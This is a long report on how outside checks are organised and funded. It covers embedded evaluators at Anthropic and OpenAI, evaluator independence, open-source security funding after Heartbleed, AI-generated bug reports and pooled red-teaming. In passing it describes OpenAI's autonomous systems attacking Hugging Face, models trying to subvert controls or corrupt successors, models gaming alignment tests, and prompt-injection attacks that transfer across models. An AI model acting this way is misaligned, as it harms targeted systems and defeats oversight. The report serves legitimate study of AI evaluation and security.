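A provider decides which evaluators to let in, so it can choose those whose terms it prefers. Suppose four evaluators are all competent to examine its next model. Three insist on publishing whatever they find, and the fourth lets the provider approve the report first. A provider that fears bad publicity will invite the fourth. The other three lose access that their research depends on, and next year one of them may offer softer terms to get back in, reasoning that somebody would have done the evaluation on those terms anyway. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop providers from seeking out favourable auditors.

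If all four evaluators agreed on minimum terms and kept to them, the provider would have to accept those terms or go without an outside evaluation. This is a form of holding out in which the evaluators withhold their credibility instead of their business. A provider that wants to reassure customers or governments needs a report that outsiders believe, and it can't write that report itself.

A provider may also have few other evaluators to turn to. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which gives the views of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier providers, describes a field in which few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and providers choose when to bring assessors in and how deeply to involve them. A dozen evaluators acting together could plausibly gain some say in those choices.

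The checklist can help even if some evaluators accept less than the minimum, because readers can see which conditions an evaluator worked under and decide how much to trust its report. But this puts pressure on a provider only if its customers or regulators read the conditions and care about them.

### From the Hugging Face attack to the September letter

In the summer of 2026, autonomous AI systems belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that details of the attack shook the AI field and that worries about catastrophic risk caught the public's attention.

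Outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. These tests also miss the dangers of internal use, such as a model trying to corrupt its successor.

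In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed that every frontier provider give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, and named METR as an example. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to providing this access immediately, whether or not other providers did.

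OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators.

The Forum published its letter on 18 September, with more than 100 signatories. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of Transluce and the auditing institute AVERI, all signing in a personal capacity. They welcomed the companies' calls and set out five conditions for credible embedded evaluations:

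1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them depending on what they find.
2. Each provider should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak to the board without interference. A provider should have only a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
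4. Providers should not punish evaluators for unflattering findings. This includes protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after a bad report.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The signatories agreed on a demand but stated no consequence for a provider that offered less, such as refusing to work with it.

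Eleven days later, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The accord describes four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and have an independent external auditor or evaluator check it too. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

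### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic was the first provider to let evaluators work inside the company. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

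Three weeks later METR published its first results from this level of access, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August, Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up was significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report, where its central estimate was just below two and it acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

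Someone who read only the public report could not have discovered that the private one expressed less certainty. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the removed information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say which findings depended on redacted evidence. A bank or ministry reading the assessment can therefore learn what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but can't check much of the reasoning.

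On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Each has its own task:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months.
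- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. The two also plan a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and other misbehaviour.
- Goodfire will use its tools to monitor and debug training.

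Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff can see selected tests, a large number of transcripts and a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI approved or declined.

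The table compares these arrangements with what the letter's signatories had asked for.

| Term | The Forum's letter | Anthropic, for METR | OpenAI, for its assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as senior staff doing comparable work | Employee-like | Selected models, data and documents |
| Scope | Models, incidents and company practices, covered by several evaluators | Risk assessments; the November one covered AI's effect on the pace of research | Agreed questions for each assessor, mainly on alignment and monitoring |
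| Duration | No minimum | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Redaction | Only to protect a short list of interests | Any non-public information | Confidential information; Transluce also can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Publication delay | Only a time-limited redaction process | No veto; METR published within three weeks of the announcement | OpenAI can request delays |
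| Funding | No payment that depends on findings; funding that survives a bad report | METR takes no payment | METR and Transluce take no payment; OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing |
| Contact with the board | Prompt and unfiltered | The accord calls for auditors to report to a board committee | Transluce's unredacted findings go to a board committee, which it can also approach directly if a dispute is not resolved |

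Both providers nearly met the letter's terms on payment and on letting evaluators explain how redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI also gave Transluce a route to its board. The biggest shortfall is in the access OpenAI granted, and Anthropic's redaction rights are also broader than the signatories wanted. Anthropic's stated reason for the November redactions might fit the letter's exception for intellectual property, but its terms would not allow a provider to remove information just because it was non-public.

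### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily letting in good evaluators but has not done what Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which he considers plausible, but it didn't mention Altman's much stronger pledge of 12 September. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat, though he hopes the pilots will lead to fuller access.

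Transluce's description of its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's supports him. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said talking to staff matters because it shows evaluators what they have overlooked.

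If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. These terms give employees reason to hesitate before telling an evaluator about a problem.

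OpenAI disputes some of this. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The company also told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz's criticism holds at least until early 2027, when, according to Transluce, both sides intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access. They have not settled the details.

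He is also sceptical about Goodfire's role, which he compares to contract work. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. The Frontier Model Forum lists three uses for outside assessors: checking the provider's tests, running different tests, and adding to the provider's own expertise. The third may make a model safer, but it gives outsiders little independent information.

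### What the letter changed

Amodei and Altman made their pledges before the Forum published its letter, so the letter can't have caused them. The more likely causes are the Hugging Face attack, public alarm and rivalry between providers, since Altman was responding to Anthropic.

There is no clear sign that either provider improved an offer because of the letter, though it could still have influenced the detailed terms. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot, and METR used the AEF-1 checklist at Anthropic, but both evaluators had already used the standard before September. Two months after the letter appeared, OpenAI told NPR that there were currently no standards for embedded evaluations.

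Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance all signed the letter. In November, Transluce accepted terms much weaker than those in the letter. The signatories had not promised to refuse weaker terms, so this was not quite a side deal, but it gave OpenAI little reason to fear that a weak offer would leave it without assessors.

Transluce had a respectable reason to accept. It will probably learn more from six weeks of restricted access than from six weeks outside, and it hopes for better access next year. But the same reasoning would apply to almost any offer of access, and other evaluators can use it too. A group that wanted to hold out would have to agree in advance on which terms its members would refuse.

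The White House accord could make such a decision more urgent. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the six companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also agreed to form internal safety teams by then, to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January, and to aim for a first board review by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and the companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

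More demand for auditors should strengthen the Forum's members, whose expertise is scarce. But a company with four weeks to find an auditor can choose a large accounting or consulting firm that never agreed to AEF-1. The announced deadlines set dates for having auditors in place but no minimum for their access or freedom to publish.

### How much assurance the new arrangements give

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels help compare these arrangements. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a starting point for every frontier provider and AAL-2 as a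 near-term goal for the most advanced.

METR's work at Anthropic seems to fall between the first two levels. METR saw extensive non-public data and disagreed with the company about the warning threshold, which suggests it did not simply accept Anthropic's account. But its November assessment concentrated on AI speeding up AI research. An AAL-2 audit would cover more of the company, including whether a thief could steal the model's weights.

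The OpenAI pilots seem closer to AAL-1, though they let evaluators see parts of training that outsiders have rarely seen. Transluce is checking selected tests and depends on OpenAI for anything more. Apollo and METR can study versions of a model from different stages of training, but within limits agreed with OpenAI. If somebody combined their findings, the four assessors could cover more of the company than any of them could alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia of auditors for this purpose.

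They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a provider changes its models. A six-week pilot can't do much about that. A team that stays inside the provider can revisit its conclusions, so the length of access matters.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Providers rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment test because its training taught it to game that kind of test. Even an evaluator with complete access would have to use its judgement, so readers need to see the evidence behind that judgement. When a provider redacts most of the evidence, readers have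 to decide how far to trust the evaluator.

### Are the evaluators independent?

Gyges doesn't trust METR to check Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of the companies' employees. An accountant with close personal ties to an audited company would normally have to step aside. Gyges also considers METR too small and notes that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority and a bank can't remove them.

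Some of the criticism concerns money. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts free use of the providers' models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges also describes a less direct link to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI. Coefficient Giving's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there. METR's recent funding includes 10 million dollars from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the research organisation RAND. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR all along but admits to having no proof.

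Bak-Coleman sees the same pattern across the Forum. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and give to charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Guidelight's chief executive, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if donors with money in oil companies funded the organisations that judged those companies' environmental records. He grants that individual evaluators may be acting honestly, but doubts that the public will see the arrangement as independent.

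People involved in the Forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and found several gaps:

- The employment question covers only people who currently work for the provider or a competitor. It misses those who left last month or are hoping for a job. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.
- A competitor's stake in the evaluator must appear in the disclosures, but AEF-1 does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Bak-Coleman found no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over it.
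- The standard can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope that the provider will invite it back.

One of the evaluators in METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company at the time, yet the correct answer to the checklist question about simultaneous employment was "No". METR disclosed the discussions even though that question didn't require it to, and Bak-Coleman learned about them from those disclosures. The Forum could close this gap by asking about past work and job offers. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving between providers and auditors in either direction, and OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also include cooling-off periods.

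The best evidence of METR's independence is that it published a disagreement with Anthropic within weeks of starting work inside the company. A captured evaluator would have had little reason to say that Anthropic might have crossed a warning threshold. But this is only one case, and it was fairly comfortable for Anthropic because METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low and Amodei had already named the acceleration of AI research as his first concern. A finding that could delay a profitable release would be a harder test of METR's independence.

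Of these problems, the hope of future access is the hardest to fix with disclosure, because every evaluator of a closed model has it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its assessments of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. METR assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which had released weights that anyone could download, without the companies' involvement. For a closed model, METR needs the provider's permission each time it wants to see more than the public does. The letter's signatories asked providers not to retaliate, but a provider displeased with a report can let an agreement expire.

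An evaluator would be safer if someone other than the provider chose it and paid it. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, that would oversee AI auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. That would help maintain standards, but someone would still have to pay for the audits. Fees from providers would make evaluators dependent on the companies they examine, while donations often come from people who have invested in those companies. The organisations that rely on the models could pay instead, but METR's reports are public, so anyone can read them without contributing. The European banks mostly avoided this free-riding problem.

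## Shared funding for open-source security since Heartbleed

Free-riding is unusually easy to see in open-source software, because anyone may use the software without paying and some projects have published how much money they receive. OpenSSL is a library of ready-made code that other programs use to encrypt connections between people's devices and the servers that handle their web pages, email and messages. When a customer logs in to a bank's website, code like this keeps the password secret as it travels to the bank.

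In April 2014 the OpenSSL team disclosed a flaw, soon named Heartbleed, in a feature that lets one computer check whether another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the same message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length matched the message. An attacker could send one word, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive the word plus whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. That could include passwords or the private keys a site uses to prove it is genuine. The developers only had to add a check on the length to fix the flaw.

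*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues) estimates that between 24 and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first, including at least 44 of the top 100. The faulty code had been in public releases for two years, where anyone could read it, before two teams, one at Google and one at the security firm Codenomicon, independently found the flaw within two weeks of each other.

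Google repaired its own servers on the day it discovered Heartbleed and told the OpenSSL team eleven days later. Cloudflare, Akamai and Facebook also learned of the flaw before the public did, but Cisco and Juniper did not. A company that searches shared code for flaws can therefore protect itself first, which gives it some reason to search even if everyone eventually benefits.

### Who had been paying for OpenSSL

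Steve Marquess raised money for the project through the OpenSSL Software Foundation, which he had co-founded. In an essay that month, which Zeus News reproduced, he wrote that the foundation received about 2,000 dollars a year in donations and had never taken in more than a million dollars in a year from all sources. The team had one full-time member. ACM Queue estimated that 2,000 dollars would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time to cover more than half a million lines of code. At the foundation's consulting rate of 250 dollars an hour, it would have bought eight hours.

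Companies paid for OpenSSL work that served their own needs, such as technical support, a new feature or help with their own systems. American defence agencies funded work to certify the code for government use, but Marquess thought this did nothing for its overall quality. Almost nobody paid for reviewing old code or managing releases, which would have helped every user. Marquess said OpenSSL had never had a security audit, according to an article carried by Portside.

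It's a little surprising that no large user stepped in. Under Olson's theory, a large member of a group will pay for a shared good alone when its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. Marquess wanted at least half a dozen full-time developers. Even at his foundation's consulting rate, they would have cost about 3 million dollars a year, which dozens of companies that relied on OpenSSL could have afforded. There were probably so many of these companies that each could assume another had looked at the code. Some may also not have known how small the team was.

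Rash (2014) called giant enterprises "takers, pure and simple" in *Heartbleed OpenSSL Bug Reveals the True Cost of Open-Source Software*. Marquess also blamed large companies and governments, but he was not surprised that a few overworked volunteers had missed a bug. He wrote that "the mystery is why it hasn't happened more often".

Individuals responded first. In the week before Marquess wrote, about 200 people donated roughly 9,000 dollars to the foundation, mostly in amounts of 5 or 10 dollars.

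### From emergency pledges to a permanent fund

The large companies followed within three weeks of the disclosure. On 24 April 2014 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative to fund software that much of the internet depends on. According to a column carried by LXer, Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Cisco and Amazon were among the companies that agreed to give 300,000 dollars each over three years. Each company would give fifty times as much a year as OpenSSL had been getting in donations. The initiative promised to pay two full-time OpenSSL developers, and later that year it offered help to the maintainer of Bash, another widely used program, after a serious flaw was found in it.

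The donors did not have to withhold anything to make OpenSSL's maintainers accept their help, because the maintainers wanted money and reviewers. They also did not need a minimum number of members, since even one company's money would have helped. A group that wants to inspect an unwilling AI provider can't get started this way, however much money it has.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), also part of the Linux Foundation, replaced the initiative in 2020 and now has more than a hundred members. Its sister project Alpha-Omega, founded in 2022, had made more than 70 grants worth over 20 million dollars in total by March 2026, according to the Linux Foundation (2026).

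Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* explains how it divided more than 7 million dollars in 2025. Over 3.5 million paid for security engineers at major open-source foundations. Another 1.75 million went to package registries, the public stores from which programmers' tools download open-source components. More than 60 security audits cost 1.25 million, or about 20,000 dollars each. At the rate OpenSSL's developers charged in 2014, 20,000 dollars would buy two weeks of one specialist's time, so these audits must have been narrow.

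Half of the money therefore went to people who could stay with a project after an audit and help fix the problems it found. Alpha-Omega extended this approach in May 2026 with its Security Engineers in Residence. It pays for 26 of them in 11 software communities, including the Linux kernel and the programming language Rust.

It is hard to tell how much safer this funding has made the software. A summary by daily.dev, *Tech leaders invest $12.5M in open source security*, credits OpenSSF with fixing 52 vulnerabilities in 2025. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* describes how a funded team helped the volunteers at Drupal, a system for running websites. From June to October 2026, Drupal issued 256 warnings about security flaws, more than in the previous two and a half years combined. Each flaw the team repaired left one fewer for attackers to use. But AI had also made flaws much easier to find, including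 for attackers, and nobody knows how many are left.

Alpha-Omega also expects its resident engineers to deal with about 7,300 findings in six months, but it projected that number from two-week surveys. All these figures come from the funders or the projects they pay. A comparison with similar projects that received no money would be more informative.

### Large users who still don't contribute

In December 2021 security teams had to respond to Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record their activity. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a short piece of text. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026) estimates that the clean-up took about 10% of a year's security effort by companies across the industry. The organisations behind that estimate were asking industry for money, but even if the true figure were a tenth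 as large, the clean-up would have cost far more than the joint funds have spent. Each company had to clean up its own systems, so none could free-ride on that part of the work.

The package registries have a more regular funding problem. In September 2025 eight organisations, including those behind the main registries for Java, Python and Rust, said in a joint statement, *Open infrastructure is not free* (Eclipse Foundation, 2025), that a small number of organisations bear most of the cost while the overwhelming majority of large-scale users contribute nothing. Many companies' automated systems repeatedly download the same components instead of keeping a copy. Sonatype, which runs the Java registry Maven Central, reports in *From Abuse to Alignment* that 1% of internet addresses were responsible for 83% of the registry's load.

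The statement's signatories proposed charging commercial users in proportion to use, or keeping ordinary access free and selling faster or more reliable service to the heaviest users. In May 2026, registry operators formed a working group to develop such schemes (Rust Foundation, 2026). The operators expect the registries to serve over 10 trillion downloads in 2026.

Registry operators have an advantage that OpenSSL's maintainers lacked. Anyone can copy OpenSSL's code without the maintainers knowing, but a registry is a service, so its operator can slow down or bill heavy users. If a few companies account for most of the traffic, the operator needs to bill only those companies. A company that avoids the charge by storing its own copies also reduces the registry's load. Charging heavy users is close to Ostrom's principle that contributions should match benefits. The operators still have to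 decide how firmly to treat companies whose donations keep some registries running.

Relying on one very large contributor is also risky, as users of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue learned in April 2025. The catalogue gives each publicly known flaw a number so that organisations can be sure they are discussing the same one. The American non-profit MITRE runs it under a contract with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. That April, MITRE confirmed that the funding would run out the next day. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports that late that night the agency found a way to continue it. The extension lasted 11 months, under a contract that CADE's *CISA extends MITRE's CVE program for 11 months* values at 57.8 million dollars.

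People close to the CVE programme immediately launched a CVE Foundation, citing worries that a global resource depended on "a single government sponsor", according to Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). Behlendorf, who had previously run OpenSSF, predicted in *CVE program averts swift end* (2025) that it would be a long time before anyone could take American money for granted again, even for something so obviously useful.

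According to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), the CVE catalogue now seems to have a protected place in the budget of the US agency that funds it. But MITRE, which makes the final decisions, has refused to show the contract even to a member of the CVE board, whose role is mostly advisory. The CVE Foundation began to reconsider its plans once the funding looked safe. Other countries had depended on US funding, and when it resumed, they lost much of their reason to replace it, though they still have little say over the terms.

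Europe has taken over some of the work. Bada (2026) reports in *Comment l'ENISA est devenue un pivot du programme CVE en neuf mois* that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, now supervises 20 organisations in the CVE programme. Eight of them used to come under MITRE.

### Cheap discoveries, expensive repairs

The catalogue is also growing faster than ever. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* cites a count of 88,601 new entries in 2026 by 29 October, 125% more than by the same date a year earlier. AI is an important reason. AWS notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found and validated more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software by February.

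Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. For years he paid people who found security flaws in it. He stopped at the start of 2026 because people were sending him AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist, with invented evidence. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he said that most reports were now good, but there were far more of them, and better reports took longer to assess. Working out whether a report described a real security flaw took hours or days. Repairing a confirmed flaw was usually quick, but few reports came with a repair.

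*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes the same pressure elsewhere. OpenSSL's security team now gets roughly 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine. Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the private list for reporting kernel flaws "almost entirely unmanageable", because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

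Finding flaws used to invite free-riding because searching took a lot of time and money, and one good search could serve everyone. AI has cut both so much that many people now search at once. After the first report of a flaw, the others add almost nothing, but the maintainer has to read each one to discover that it is a duplicate. The shortage is now in checking and repairing flaws, and most of that work still falls on a few people. Some banks told the software security company Chainguard that they could now find flaws they were not equipped to fix.

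At least five joint efforts to deal with this appeared in mid-2026. One of them, Athena, is a coalition of about two dozen companies, led by Chainguard, that combines duplicate reports and sends them to maintainers in batches. According to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026), by late June it had processed more than 20,000 findings and written over 2,000 fixes for 500 projects.

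Sorting AI bug reports can greatly reduce the load on maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. But somebody has to pay for the sorting, and *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that many projects lack reliable funding for basic upkeep.

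### When AI providers fund the maintainers

In March 2026 Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave 12.5 million dollars to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. Alpha-Omega wants to help at least 10,000 critical projects use advanced AI for security before attackers get the same abilities, and to prepare 100,000 maintainers to use it. If it split the whole sum among those 10,000 projects, each would get 1,250 dollars, less than OpenSSL received in a year before Heartbleed. Shared tools and advice can help projects more than separate grants of that size. Even in the Linux Foundation's announcement of the funding, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, said that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing. He thought projects also needed OpenSSF's practical help with sorting reports.

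Anthropic made further commitments through Project Glasswing, its restricted programme for using a powerful model to find flaws. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists 2.5 million dollars for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, 1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j, and up to 100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. The credits, worth up to 25 times as much as the cash, cost Anthropic less than their face value and get people used to its product.

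The Apache Software Foundation has since started a Responsible AI initiative with a target of $10 million. Of the first $1.75 million, $1.5 million came from Anthropic and the rest from Alpha-Omega, which Anthropic also funds. Apache's president said that support like Anthropic's helps ensure the independence of the systems "that keep the world running".

Of the eight backers Alpha-Omega names, seven are AI developers or belong to companies that develop AI, and the eighth is the bank Citi. The AI companies have good reasons to pay, since their products contain a lot of open-source software. Their models also create some of the extra work that the grants help maintainers handle. But the companies decide how much to give, and nothing obliges them to give more as the number of reports grows.

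For now, this money creates less of a conflict than it would for an evaluator such as METR. Alpha-Omega's grantees examine open-source code and don't judge the companies that fund them. Alpha-Omega says the resident engineers' role is "not an audit or enforcement function". An engineer who finds a security flaw in the Linux kernel has no reason to hide it from Google, which would want it fixed.

The conflict would become serious if maintainers wanted the providers, for example, to stop users from sending unchecked reports in bulk, or to delay a model that finds flaws faster than anyone can repair them. The foundations best placed to demand such changes would be demanding them from their main donors. In their September letter, the evaluators asked providers to keep funding those who publish unflattering findings, but the Linux Foundation's announcement of the March grants contains no such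 promise.

Some evidence suggests that the donors have not silenced the organisations they fund. Alpha-Omega signed the registries' 2025 statement, which blamed AI for an explosion of "often wasteful" automated use. It also signed the follow-up in May 2026, two months after the new grants. The criticism was fairly mild, though, and neither statement accused a particular AI provider.

The registries would have a safer kind of income if they charged heavy users, as they plan to. An AI provider that paid for its downloads at the same rate as everyone else could not easily stop paying after a critical report, because its programmers would still need the downloads.

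## Pooled red-teaming and shared reports of AI flaws

Anyone can search OpenSSL's code for flaws without permission, but outsiders can usually reach a closed AI model only through the provider's service, whose terms may forbid them to seek harmful answers. These limits make it harder to red-team the model, which means trying to make it fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. Large groups have red-teamed frontier models together several times since 2023, with the providers' cooperation.

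### What extra testers contribute

The simplest gain from pooling is more attempts. Suppose one attack in 200 works on a model. A team that tries 100 attacks has a 39% chance of finding at least one that works, while ten such teams together have a chance of over 99%. This assumes all attacks are equally likely to work, but in practice a few people are far better than the rest at finding ones that do.

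*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 464 participants. With small changes in wording, the most versatile attack worked in 21 of 41 test scenarios and against nine of 13 models. One participant wrote all 63 successful versions of it. This is close to the model in which only the best single effort counts, but the organisers couldn't know beforehand who would make that effort.

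Some flaws take local knowledge to find. In 2024, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, ran a test of cultural bias. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how Thai testers gave a model a false and insulting explanation of a Thai idiom about older women. The model repeated the insult instead of correcting it. A team that knew no Thai would probably not have thought to ask the question or noticed that the answer was wrong.

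A flaw found in one model is often present in others. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on all the models. Only 44 of these attacks had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to attack, but each of the other models was vulnerable to between 44% and 81% of those. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a less secure model from the Chinese company Alibaba, never worked on Opus. The provider with the most secure model therefore tends to have the findings that would help its rivals most, and it has little commercial reason to share them.

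### DEF CON and Singapore

The first big public red-teaming exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran the event, and the White House and several technology companies sponsored it. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, each participant had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks. If everyone used the full time, they put in about 1,870 hours in total, roughly what one person works in a year.

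The companies supplied the models, according to Mislove (2023), writing for the White House in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*. They also helped report the results. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes the organisers' report, whose writers came from Humane Intelligence, Cohere and Google. The writers said they had worked independently, but they showed the report to the event's partners, including companies, before publishing it. The White House science office and a group of members of Congress also received the data, according to Crouse (2023), in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*.

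Countries in Asia had more say over the Singapore challenge. IMDA and Humane Intelligence worked with partner institutes in nine countries to recruit 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology. The experts first chose which biases mattered most in their own countries. The Indian group added caste to the list, and the South Korean group added physical appearance. The experts then tested four codenamed models: Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and AI Singapore's SEA-LION.

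The experts were told to write as ordinary users, not as attackers. In half a day they flagged 2,209 answers, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them as harmful. In 86% of the accepted cases, a single prompt was enough to produce the harmful answer. Another 308 people took part online and added 1,887 accepted cases.

It was sometimes hard to decide what counted as harmful. When a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner, one model suggested cities in Bihar. A tester flagged this as bias, but IMDA's report notes that many Indians look for a partner from their own region.

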